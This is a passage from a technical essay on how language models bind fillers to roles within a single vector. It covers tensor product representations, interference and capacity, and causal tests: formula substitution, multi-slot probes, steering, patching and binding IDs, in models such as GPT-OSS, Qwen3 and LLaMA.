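Smolensky calls this step unbinding. Dual vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

Orthogonal roles of length 1 are the simplest case, because each role vector is then its own dual. Let the fillers be $f_1 = (1, 2)$ and $f_2 = (3, 1)$, and the roles $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 1)$. The table is

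$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by $r_1$ returns $(1, 2)$. Swapping the fillers swaps the columns, so the table preserves the order. Each item has a column of its own here, like a register in a computer. According to Smolensky, most earlier networks that stored structured data used registers of this kind, and the tensor product includes them as a special case.

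### When the roles overlap

Now change the second role to $r_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with the first by 0.6. The table becomes

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 2.8 & 2.4 \\ 2.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Reading the first item along its own role vector gives $T r_1 = (2.8, 2.6)$, which is $f_1 + 0.6 f_2$, the right filler plus 0.6 times the wrong one. Reading with the dual vectors $u_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $u_2 = (0, 1.25)$ instead recovers $f_1 = (1, 2)$ and $f_2 = (3, 1)$ exactly.

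As in the earlier example with the direction $(1, -0.75)$, the exact readout amplifies noise by a factor of 1.25. For two roles with overlap $c$, the factor is $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which grows to 2.3 at an overlap of 0.9 and to 7.1 at 0.99, where the roles are almost impossible to tell apart.

When the table is noisy, it might therefore be better to read along the role vector and accept some interference. Let $F$ be the typical size of an entry in the other filler, and $\sigma$ the typical size of the independent noise in each entry of the table. The average squared error is $c^2F^2 + \sigma^2$ along the role vector and $\sigma^2/(1 - c^2)$ along the dual vector. The dual vector has the smaller error when $\sigma < F\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is $0.8F$ in the example, so the role vector is the better choice for these two roles only when the noise is very heavy.

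When there are more roles than dimensions in the role vectors, dual vectors can't exist for all of them, but the simple readout still works approximately. Smolensky calculates that random role vectors in $N$ dimensions overlap by about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$ on average, or 0.08 for $N = 100$. At that rate, about 13 items fit before the sizes of the intrusions add up to that of the correct filler. He considers this estimate very conservative because intrusions partly cancel. With random signs, 12 intrusions would typically combine to only about 0.35 of the size of a filler. The readout gets gradually worse as items are added, which Smolensky calls graceful saturation, whereas a set of registers can't store another item once it is full.

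Because the product treats fillers and roles alike, we can also find where a filler occurs. In "aba", unbinding with the dual vector for "a" returns $r_1 + r_3$, the sum of the role vectors for its two positions.

Even perfect roles can't keep two structures apart if both structures use the same ones. Suppose a vector stores the pairs "ab" and "cd" with only the roles "first" and "second". It then contains "a" and "c" as first items and "b" and "d" as second items, which also describes the pairs "ad" and "cb". This is the binding problem again, because the vector doesn't record which first item belongs with which second item. The same happens if a model stores two people and two traits under the roles "person" and "trait".

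Smolensky's alternative uses the neighbouring item as the role, so "a" fills the role "before b" and "c" fills "before d", which keeps the two pairs apart. Similarly, a model could use each name as the role for a trait, binding "tall" to Alice and "short" to Bob. Whether tensor products solve the binding problem therefore depends on the choice of roles, and a poor choice can merge distinct structures.

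### Role slots as families of feature directions

A tensor product is a table, while the residual stream is a single vector. McCoy and colleagues bridge the gap by listing all the table's entries in one column and applying a linear map $W$ and a constant $b$:

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b .$$

This form is a special case of the matrices $A$ and $B$ above. If the roles have two dimensions, $W$ splits into two blocks, $W_1$ and $W_2$, one for each column of the table. A filler $f$ in role $(0.6, 0.8)$ then contributes $(0.6W_1 + 0.8W_2)f$ to the vector. Each role has its own matrix, which is a weighted sum of the same few blocks.

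Each combination of filler and role also has its own direction in the stream, such as "cats as subject" or "cats as object". These are ordinary feature directions, and they obey the linear representation hypothesis. What sets them apart is how they overlap. If $W$ preserves lengths and angles, then

$$\langle f_i \otimes r_j,\ f_k \otimes r_l \rangle = \langle f_i, f_k \rangle\, \langle r_j, r_l \rangle ,$$

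so the overlap between two combinations is the overlap of their fillers times the overlap of their roles. With a role overlap of 0.6, "dogs as object" causes a false reading of 0.6 for "dogs as subject". A word whose vector overlaps with that of "dogs" by 0.5 causes a false reading of 0.5 in the same role but only 0.3 in the other one. A reader of such a vector should therefore tend to confuse an item with the same item in another role, or with a similar item in the same role.

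This shared structure could mislead analysts. Suppose every vector has the form $x + Ay$, where $x$ describes the current token, $y$ describes the previous one, and both draw on the same $m$ features. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that a sparse autoencoder would probably find $2m$ directions, because each $v_i$ has an "echo" at $Av_i$. Counting the latents would then count every concept twice. The two directions might also affect the output differently. A probe trained on neutral words that follow toxic ones could learn the echo direction for toxicity, but subtracting that direction may do little if the model relies mainly on the toxicity of the current word.

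Wattenberg and Viégas present this as plausible, not as a finding. They suggest looking for a single linear map that pairs up many redundant features in a dictionary. Finding one would be strong evidence for echoes. Zhang and McCoy work in the opposite direction, starting from a tensor product model and deriving the weights of a sparse autoencoder with one latent for each combination of filler and role. Each latent's reading direction comes from a filler vector and the dual vector of a role, so latents that look unrelated can be built from the same few parts.

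### The dimension budget

If every item has its own subspace, eight items of 512 dimensions fill a stream of 4,096. Each can be read back exactly, but the stream has no room for a ninth item or for anything else the model has to keep at that token. A head with 128 internal dimensions can write only a quarter of an item, so filling all eight slots would take 32 heads.

Overlapping slots don't help if the items use all their dimensions. Suppose eight random maps each spread an item of 512 numbers over the whole stream. Reading one item back then picks up about an eighth of the squared length of every other item, since the reading covers 512 of the 4,096 dimensions. With eight items of equal length, the squared error is 7/8 of the item's own squared length. Dual reading maps could remove this error, but they would amplify noise heavily, and they can't exist for more than eight such items.

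The comparison changes when items are sparse. By the earlier rule for a decoder with a threshold of 0.5, $k$ active features out of $d$ need about $8k \ln d$ dimensions. Suppose any of 28,000 features can occur in each of eight roles.

| Layout | Directions stored | Active features it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate subspaces of 512 dimensions | 28,000 in each | About 6 in each, 48 in total |
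| Eight overlapping slots in 4,096 dimensions | 224,000 | About 41 in total |

The overlapping layout has slightly less total capacity, because the decoder has to rule out false readings from all eight roles. But it is more flexible for sparse items, because they can share that capacity. One item could have 30 active features while the others have one or two each, or the model could add roles and store twelve items with three features each. These figures assume random directions and would change if training placed the directions more carefully.

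Nested structures need many more numbers. In a tree, an item may be the subject of a clause that is the object of another clause, and each level multiplies the size of an exact tensor product by $d$. Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026), in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, calculate that a tree of depth 5 with 128-dimensional vectors takes about 30 billion numbers.

Other binding schemes keep the size fixed. If the roles consist of +1s and −1s, for example, one can multiply filler and role coordinate by coordinate, written $f \odot r$. Multiplying by $r_1$ again undoes the first binding, because each sign squared is 1:

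$$r_1 \odot (f_1 \odot r_1 + f_2 \odot r_2) = f_1 + (f_2 \odot r_1 \odot r_2) .$$

The bracket on the right is a scrambled copy of $f_2$ with the same length as $f_2$. This makes the result a poor reconstruction of $f_1$, but its inner product with $f_1$ is much higher than with an unrelated filler. A reader can therefore compare it with a list of known fillers and choose the closest. Pence and colleagues distinguish recall (finding what is stored under a role) from recognition (checking whether a given filler is stored there).

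Interference also limits recognition. By the same square-root rule as for packed features, 1,000 items in 128 dimensions produce interference almost three times as strong as the item being recognized. The memory that Pence and colleagues propose supports recognition but not exact recall. It needs much shorter vectors for its vocabulary, but its interference still grows with the square root of the number of items divided by the size of the memory.

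A model can also store a pointer to another token instead of a copy of its content. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as adding $A p_j$ to a token's vector, where $p_j$ is the position vector of the other token. A position takes up far fewer dimensions than all the model's information about a token, but the model then needs another attention step to read the content.

### One feature for every pair

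A simpler account treats "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated features, which also solves the binding problem without a theory of roles. McCoy and colleagues doubt this account because the model would have to learn an independent representation for every combination of word and position. Zhang and McCoy add that it leaves out how the combinations relate to each other.

The stream has enough room for such a scheme. Combining 50,000 words with ten roles gives 500,000 combinations, and 4,096 dimensions have space for billions of nearly orthogonal directions. The number of parameters is a bigger problem. Storing an independent direction for each combination would take about 2 billion parameters. Using a 512-dimensional filler vector for each word and one matrix for each role would take about 47 million, with 26 million for the words and 21 million for the roles.

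The two accounts also predict different behavior for new combinations. If the directions are independent, a word that never occurred as a subject in training has no learned direction for that role, whereas a shared role matrix would still give it one. Researchers can test this by fitting a tensor product model without certain combinations and then checking its predictions for them. A model might also use both schemes, with independent features for frequent phrases and shared roles for everything else.

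If models do use products, analysts will have trouble listing the resulting features. Wattenberg and Viégas note that binding $m$ features to $m$ others produces up to $m^2$ combinations, so binding 1,000 features to 1,000 others could produce a million. The training data might contain enough examples for a dictionary to learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but too few for it to learn "inspiring architecture". A missing latent would then be weak evidence that the model can't represent the combination.

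### Attention as approximate binding

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes that attention performs a soft version of these operations. The keys act as roles and the values as fillers. A query specifies the role to look up, and the attention weights do the unbinding. The residual stream then stores the retrieved fillers as a sum.

The mathematics supports part of this analogy. If we bind every value $v_j$ to its key $k_j$ in a tensor product and read the sum with a query $q$, we get

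$$\Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big) q = \sum_j \langle k_j, q \rangle\, v_j .$$

This is what an attention head would compute without softmax. With the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the query $(1, 0)$, it returns $v_1 + 0.6v_2$, the same intrusion as before. Softmax suppresses the intrusion. If the head first multiplies the scores by 10, to get 10 and 6, softmax turns them into weights of 0.982 and 0.018.

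But softmax needs a separate score for every item, and those scores aren't available once several items are summed. The head's output also contains the values without their keys, so the model still needs different value-output maps or a nonlinear layer to keep the items apart at the destination. The analogy therefore describes lookup among token slots better than storage in role slots.

According to Dhayalkar, attention comes closest to true binding when the keys are nearly orthogonal, each head attends to only a few tokens, and normalisation keeps the vectors on a consistent scale. Real models often fall short of these conditions because their keys overlap, many heads serve several functions at once, attention can be diffuse, and mixing across layers entangles roles with fillers. Dhayalkar suggests that this interference could explain why language models confuse variables or give inconsistent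 answers to related questions. The paper doesn't test this experimentally, but it proposes measuring how well a probe can recover a filler from its role, and how quickly recovery gets worse as more bindings share a vector.

A hand-built network can satisfy the second condition. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) translates symbolic programs into the weights of a modified transformer with discrete attention. Given one example, such as a passive sentence turned into a logical formula, the network can infer the template and fill it with new symbols. This shows that a transformer-like architecture can manipulate structured symbols, but the researchers leave open how trained language models do it.

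## Testing whether a language model keeps separate slots in one vector

A hand-built network can bind fillers to roles, but training might not produce anything similar. To find out, both McCoy and colleagues and Zhang and McCoy fit an explicit role-filler formula to a model's vectors, then replace those vectors with the formula's output and check what happens. Bogdan and Lindsey instead train a probe that can read the same vector in several ways, and look at which ways it learns to use. The probe can find slots that nobody proposed, whereas the formula tests a proposed set of roles. With either method, researchers must also change the vector to show that the model uses a slot.

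### Fitting a formula and substituting the result

McCoy and colleagues call their procedure DISCOVER. It has four steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which assigns each item in the input a role. In the list "Q M Z", the roles might be "first", "second" and "third".
2. Adjust the filler vectors, role vectors and linear map of the tensor product formula until its output comes as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
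3. For new inputs, replace the network's vector with the formula's output.
4. Count how often the rest of the network still produces the entire correct answer.

The formula never receives the vector it replaces. It builds a substitute from the fillers and roles alone, and it can fail. With roles counted from the left, for example, it forces the vectors for four lists to satisfy

$$h(\text{Q M Z}) - h(\text{Q S}) + h(\text{V S}) = h(\text{V M Z}),$$

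because the pairs they share cancel. A network that stored each list in its own arbitrary way would break this rule.

McCoy and colleagues first trained four kinds of small network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The best roles were based on each letter's position from both ends, as in "first from the left and third from the right". With these roles, the substituted vectors gave correct answers 97.3 percent of the time for the worst combination of network and task, and more than 99 percent for the other eleven. Giving every letter the same role worked badly, except on networks trained to sort, where the input order doesn't matter. There were 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours and only 21 based on two-ended positions, yet the neighbour roles did worse, so the number of adjustable vectors doesn't explain the good results.

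Passing the test doesn't show which roles the network itself uses, though. A scheme that counts positions from both ends includes counting from the left as a special case, so a network that used only positions counted from the left would also pass.

### Variance explained and answers preserved

Zhang and McCoy fitted the same formula, which they call a tensor product encoder, to three groups of networks. The first group consisted of small networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. The second consisted of sentence-embedding models, which are trained to turn a whole text into one vector, and the third of language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). The second and third groups read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with the roles subject, verb and object. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy used the last layer's vector at the period.

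| Vectors | Share of variance explained | Correct answers after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent networks | 0.83 to 0.99, average 0.94 | 99.97 percent on average |
| Three sentence-embedding models | 0.90 to 0.94 | No test |
| Three language models | 0.64 to 0.74 | No test |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is weaker for language models because training never required the period's vector to represent the sentence. The figure of 0.64 doesn't show how much the weaker fit matters, because the variance a formula misses may or may not affect the output. In one of the small networks that reversed lists, the formula explained only 83 percent of the variance, yet the substituted vectors gave the right answer every time, so the missing 17 percent evidently wasn't necessary. In the concept vectors, however, 6 to 7 percent of the variance had most of the effect on the output.

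Zhang and McCoy did test causal effects in the language models with a variant of patching. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "actor". Ordinary patching copies in a vector from a run with a different subject. They instead calculated one run's vector from the other's, using the formula's predicted difference between the two subjects. Across layers and token positions, the calculated patches had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary ones, with correlations above 0.999. This is an easier test than full substitution because the formula has to predict only how the vector changes with the subject, and whatever it fails to explain is left unchanged in the vector.

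### Sentences in the vector of a period

McCoy and colleagues substituted vectors from language models. For each of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27b, they trained a decoder to rebuild the preceding text from the vector at the period alone. The decoders always rebuilt sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" correctly. They usually got more than 85 percent of noun lists right, and more than half of longer sentences with varied grammar, where a single wrong word counted as failure.

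On lists and simple sentences, the decoders did about as well with the formula's vectors as with the real ones. On longer sentences, they did better with the formula's vectors. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 71 percent with the model's own vectors to 96 percent with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues argue that the model's vectors have an imperfect role-filler structure, and that the formula supplies a clean version of it. That seems plausible, since the decoder was trained only on the real vectors. But the formula receives every word of the sentence as input, so it can also restore words that the model's vector recorded too faintly for the decoder to read. Only the 71 percent therefore measures how well the decoder can recover words from the model's own vectors.

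Positions counted from both ends also worked better here than grammatical roles such as "subject of the main clause", so the period's vector seems to record mainly word order.

### Replacing the vectors inside GPT-OSS

A separate decoder can read information that the model itself does not use. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS-20B while it performed six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced the input's vectors at every layer, except those for wording that was the same in every example, and left the instructions' vectors unchanged.

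The most successful formula stored the current word and all earlier words at each token. Each role combined a word's own position with the position where the model stores a copy of it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" holds "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun". With this formula, average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own. Formulas that stored only the current word at each token did worse, which suggests that the model's answers depend on copies of earlier words.

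The researchers wrote a parser for each task to supply the roles. In the Python task, for example, the parser identified which list belonged to which variable, so the vectors that the formula gave GPT-OSS already contained a correct analysis. The substitution shows that the model can work from such vectors, but editing the model's own vectors is a better test of whether it builds them the same way.

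### Moving a word to another role

In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the formula predicts what "polite" contributes as an adjective of the object, and what it would contribute as an adjective of the subject. Subtracting the first contribution and adding the second should make the model behave as if the economists were polite.

The two overlapping roles from the earlier tensor product example show the arithmetic. Let the filler vector of "polite" be $(1, 2)$, the object role $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the subject role $(1, 0)$. The edit adds

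$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \big[(1, 0) - (0.6, 0.8)\big] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & -1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

to the table, and the linear map turns this into a vector to add to the residual stream. The edit doesn't depend on the other words in the sentence. In GPT-OSS, it takes many such additions, because every later token may hold its own copy of "polite".

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS and succeeded 90.3 percent of the time on average. Most of the edits they describe in detail did somewhat better than that:

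| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to 8, so that the answer goes from −14 to −34 | 97.8 percent |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8 percent |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 percent |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 percent |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2 percent |
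| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8 percent |

These edits can't have worked by altering a built-in position vector, because GPT-OSS, like Gemma 2, doesn't add one to the stream. In two of the sentence tasks, edits succeeded when they respected grammar but mostly failed when they respected only word order. There is therefore good evidence in this model for both the formula's roles and the causal effects of editing them, at least on short inputs built from templates.

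McCoy and colleagues also repeated the edits on only the target word's own token, leaving its copies at other tokens unchanged. Changing which word was there still worked almost as well, but moving a word to another role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to read a word's identity mainly from that word's own token, while information about its role is spread over many tokens.

### Words in roles the formula has not seen

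A good fit doesn't show that different roles share the same filler vectors. When Zhang and McCoy fitted the language models, they gave each word a filler vector of 256 numbers, but their sentences used only 82 different nouns and verbs. In 256 dimensions, 82 vectors can all be linearly independent, and then a separate map for each role can send each word to any direction. The formula could therefore fit a model with unrelated directions for "chef as subject" and "chef as object" just as well as a model with a systematic rule.

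Withholding some pairs during fitting, such as "scientist" as a subject, can distinguish the two cases. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this on artificial models whose structure they knew. The formula generalised to withheld pairs only when the model had systematic binding.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline: a formula without systematic binding that places the familiar letters correctly and orders the others at random. If a list of six letters contains three withheld pairs, there are $3! = 6$ possible orders for those three letters, so the formula would be right one time in six. With $n$ withheld pairs, the baseline is $1/n!$, or 50 percent for two pairs and about 4 percent for four.

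The formula clearly beat this baseline for the period vectors of all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. It also clearly beat the baseline for every small network except the standard transformer trained to interleave letters. Zhang and McCoy's own tests with withheld pairs covered small networks and sentence-embedding models. In the small networks, substitution accuracy averaged 94 percent on inputs with those pairs. In the embedding models, the variance explained fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

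This is the best evidence against the idea that a model learns a separate, unrelated feature for every pair, though it doesn't rule out some such features alongside the shared structure. The researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula. GPT-OSS's training data presumably included these common words in all of these roles, so the result doesn't show that the model could handle combinations absent from its training data. Other studies have found that neural networks often fail on such combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might build systematic vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

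### A probe with several ways to read

Bogdan and Lindsey's probe doesn't need a list of roles. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, or entities, in four sentences each. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". They took 32 vectors per prompt from layer 45 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, one at the period ending each sentence. The probe's task at each period is to predict the trait of every character described so far.

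The probe has four sets of reading directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots. Each set is an ordinary linear classifier for the 15 traits. For each character, a router looks at the vector and decides how much to rely on each set. The prediction for character $e$ at token $t$ is

$$p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^\top h_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\big(R_e^\top h_t\big),$$

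where $W_k$ holds the reading directions of slot $k$ and $R_e$ is the router for character $e$. Nothing in the training labels tells the probe what any slot should mean.

With only one slot, the probe gives the same answer for every character at a given token. The second slot brought by far the largest gain:

| Slots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new prompts | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

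These averages are low because most of the predictions concern characters from much earlier in the text. Each prompt requires 144 predictions, of which 32 are about the current character and 28 about the previous one. A probe that was perfect on the current character and guessed the rest would score 27 percent. If it were also perfect on the previous character, it would score 46 percent. These scores are close to the measured accuracies for one and two slots, respectively.

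The routers confirm this interpretation. In the four-slot probe, the current-entity slot handled each character's trait at that character's own tokens, and the prior-entity slot handled it at the next character's tokens. Traits from further back were harder to read, except the first character's, which stayed readable deep into the text. Separate probes for every combination of token and character showed the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on the routing. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also gained most from a second slot.

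The slots follow the order of the characters. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the same two slots appeared, and neither was fixed to one speaker. An additional slot held earlier characters described by the same speaker, but extra slots varied between models.

The reading directions of the two main slots had a correlation of 0.11, which is an angle of about 84 degrees if treated as a cosine similarity. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions typically have a correlation below 0.02, so this is more than chance would produce. Bogdan and Lindsey also compared how the fifteen traits were arranged within each slot. For each slot, they calculated how similar the two directions were in each of the 105 pairs of traits. The correlation between the two lists of similarities was only 0.34, so two traits with similar directions in one slot often had less similar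 directions in the other.

### Stored traits and used traits

A probe can show that Alice's trait is readable at Bob's tokens, but not that the model reads it there. To test whether it does, Bogdan and Lindsey used shorter lists that give each of six characters one sentence, such as "Alice is tall." In one list, Alice comes second, followed by Bob, who is cool, then Carol and David. They ran 200 trials for each of four questions.

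To test how the model answers "Who came after Alice?", researchers made a second prompt in which Alice and Carol trade places, so that the right answer changes from Bob to David. They then patched the keys and values of Bob's and David's tokens from the second prompt into the first. Bob and David have the same names and traits in both prompts, so their tokens differ only in their information about the previous character. The patch moved the model's answer towards David. Patching keys had more effect than patching values, as expected if the model finds Bob by looking for a token marked "the previous character is Alice".

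Patching would have been misleading for the question "Do any adjacent characters have opposite traits?", because a token copied from a prompt with a conflict might already carry the conclusion that there is one. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore used steering. They estimated a direction for each previous trait by averaging the vectors at trait tokens that came after a character with that trait. At "cool" in Bob's sentence, they then subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". Doing this at the input of the MLPs made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering the opposite way made it less likely. Steering the keys and values had no such effect. The MLPs evidently combine the two slots, much as a neuron computes the AND of two features.

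The other two questions asked whether anyone in the list was tall, and what the tall character's name was. The four experiments came out as follows:

| Question | Changing the character's own tokens | Changing the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Clear effect |
| Are there opposite neighbours? | No clear effect, since steering either way produced more "yes" | Effect in the expected direction |
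| Is anyone tall? | More "yes" | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character called? | Answer changes | No effect |

The model thus uses the copy of Alice's trait at Bob's tokens to compare neighbours, but not to recall facts about Alice. The failure on "Is anyone tall?" is stronger evidence of this than the failure on the naming test, because the patched prompt had a copy of "tall" at Bob's tokens and no tall character elsewhere, and the model still didn't report one. In the naming test, Alice's own tokens still supplied the original answer, so the model may have used those instead of the copy. Testing whether it can use the copy when it has to would require removing the trait from Alice's tokens and leaving it at Bob's.

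The patches and steering vectors also change more than the slots the probe found. Patching Bob's tokens transfers everything that differs between the two runs at those tokens. The sequence test depends on names, while the probe learned only traits. The experiments therefore show how the model uses information about the previous character, but not that it reads this information along the probe's directions.

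### Two bindings on one token

Most sentences let a model avoid the problem, because each fact has tokens of its own. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for sentences that don't:

> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

The model then has to complete a statement such as "Alice is the one who prepares". The object hasn't appeared yet when the model reads "Alice prepares", so the token "food" seems the natural place to store both that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it.

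The first of two control conditions stated the four facts in separate sentences ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). The second put the object first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so that the model could store each fact at a person's name.

Guessing between the two objects gives 50 percent accuracy. A model that stored only one of the two facts at each object would answer half of the questions correctly and guess the other half, for a total of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75$ percent. A score of up to 75 percent is therefore not evidence that a model can store both.

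Qwen3-32B, the model from the slot experiments, scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect with separate sentences and did much better with the object first than with the original wording.

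The controls show that neither the facts nor the number of people caused the failures. They don't fully isolate the effect of storing two facts at one token, because the original sentences also use a rarer construction than the controls. A model could fail to parse that construction and so never have both facts to store.

Success is also ambiguous because a model could pass in several ways. Bogdan and Lindsey list three: joining each person and verb into a single direction, using separate slots at the object's token, or spreading the two facts over the object and the following period. The design permits a fourth, because each person prepares one thing and consumes the other, so a model that has stored only "Bob consumes food" can infer that Bob prepares drinks. Adding a third object that nobody consumes or prepares in the expected pattern would make this shortcut less useful. Telling the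 other three apart would require access to the vectors of the models that pass, and those models are closed.

### Whether the two lines of evidence conflict

A trained decoder can recover who did what to whom from the formula's vectors for sentences with two full clauses, while in the probe, Qwen3-32B can't reliably answer questions about two facts that share an object. Both results can hold because a trained decoder can read content that the model's own attention heads don't retrieve. In the formula's test sentences, every noun and verb also has its own token in each clause, so the model never has to rely on the copy at the period.

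In both GPT-OSS and Qwen3-32B, the copies of an item's information at other tokens seem to matter more for relations between items than for recalling a single item. McCoy and colleagues could change a word's identity in GPT-OSS by editing mostly its own token, but had to edit many tokens to change its role. Qwen3-32B relied on a character's own tokens for direct recall, but also used the copies at later tokens to answer questions about neighbours. The models and tasks differ, so the parallel is only suggestive.

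The correlation of 0.34 between the slots' similarity structures is compatible with the formula, though it is too weak for one slot to be a rotated copy of the other, even with a change of scale. In a rotated copy, any two traits would be as similar as they were in the original slot. But the formula allows a different linear map for each role, and such a map can change similarities a great deal. Suppose three traits have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ in the current-entity slot, so the third overlaps with each of the others by 0.71. A map that triples the second coordinate sends them to $(1, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(0.71, 2.12)$. After rescaling to length 1, the third direction overlaps with the first by 0.32 and with the second by 0.95.

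The weak correlation may also be partly due to the probe. It compares reading directions, which can differ from the directions that store the traits. Noise in the estimates would lower the correlation further. One could check for this by training two probes on separate halves of the prompts and comparing the same slot in both. If those similarities correlated at only 0.5, for instance, 0.34 between different slots would no longer look low.

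A general linear map can't fail on the present data, however. If the 15 traits have linearly independent directions in the current-entity slot, a linear map can send them to any 15 directions in the prior-entity slot. Testing the claim that a shared formula connects the slots requires more traits than the formula has dimensions for its fillers. If the direction for "patient" were 0.6 times "calm" plus 0.8 times "nurturing" in the current-entity slot, for example, a linear map would have to give the same mixture in the prior-entity slot. One could then fit the map without "patient" and check this prediction.

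Separate probes share a formula in at least one model, a transformer trained on Othello, where linear probes can read the contents of each square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a single probe with one vector per square, one per color and a shared matrix that binds them. They could recover the separate linear probes from the single probe's parameters. A board has a fixed set of squares and few possible contents, so this doesn't settle how a language model stores traits of characters.

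The deciding experiment would apply the formula to Qwen3-32B, the model in which the slots were found. Researchers could collect its vectors for several hundred traits, estimate the stored directions from averages, and fit a formula with the roles "current entity" and "prior entity", leaving some traits out of the "prior entity" role. If the formula predicted the withheld directions better than a baseline with an unrelated direction for each pair of trait and role, the two slots would use the same trait representations. Steering with a predicted direction should then make Qwen3-32B report a conflict between neighbours. If the predictions failed even though the directions could be estimated reliably, the slots would be real but would use separate codes for the same traits.

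## Testing how a model finds the right position again

Content stored at many token positions is useful only if the model can find the right position from a later token. In "Ann loves pie, Tim loves jam. What does Tim love?", the two foods are in different token slots, and the model has to answer from the slot at "jam". An attention head can pick that slot only if the vector at the end of the question contains something that matches the vector at "jam" better than it matches the vector at "pie".

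### Place, name or pointer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three things that a model could match on:

- The group's place in the order (the positional mechanism). Tim is in the second group, so the model looks for the food in the second group.
- The name (the lexical mechanism). The vector at "jam" can hold a copy of "Tim", because "Tim" comes earlier in the text. The model looks for the food marked "Tim".
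- A pointer to the answer (the reflexive mechanism). An earlier step has already worked out which token holds the answer, and the end of the question carries a pointer to that token.

The pointer helps the model answer "Who loves jam?" The answer, "Tim", comes before "jam", and a token can't attend to later ones, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain "jam". But the vector at "jam" can copy a pointer from Tim's token. The "jam" in the question then retrieves that pointer, and the last token uses it to find "Tim".

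In ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. "Position" can also mean either the token number or the group number. If we put "As everyone knows," in front of the example, every token number changes, but Tim is still in the second group.

### Moving the stored vectors

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) tested whether models look items up by token position. They gave LLaMA-30B short texts about where two people live, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in.

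In one experiment, researchers replaced the vectors at "France" with those of the first country in a different text. Suppose that country was Italy and its resident was Carol. LLaMA then gave Rome as Alice's city and still gave Bangkok as Bob's. The model assigned Italy to Alice even though the new vectors might have contained a copy of "Carol".

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the positions of the two countries. Like Gemma 2, LLaMA encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so they could leave the stored vectors unchanged and alter only the positions that the attention heads used. If LLaMA looked up countries by token position, it would now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok, but it still answered Paris. Swapping the positions of the two names also made almost no difference.

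Exchanging the countries did have a small effect: a country at a later position became somewhat more probable for both people. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each answer's median score. This correction is reasonable for testing whether the model has stored the pairs, but someone using the model gets the uncorrected answer.

Their explanation for why the pairs survive is that each vector carries a tag, which they call a binding ID. For a name $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$, the stored vectors are

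$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad \text{and} \quad f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

and the model answers with the country whose tag matches that of the name. The tags move with the vectors, so changing the apparent positions doesn't separate Alice from France.

If this account is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country tags by subtracting the first country's vector from the second's and averaging over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular countries and names. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for names.

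| Tags exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
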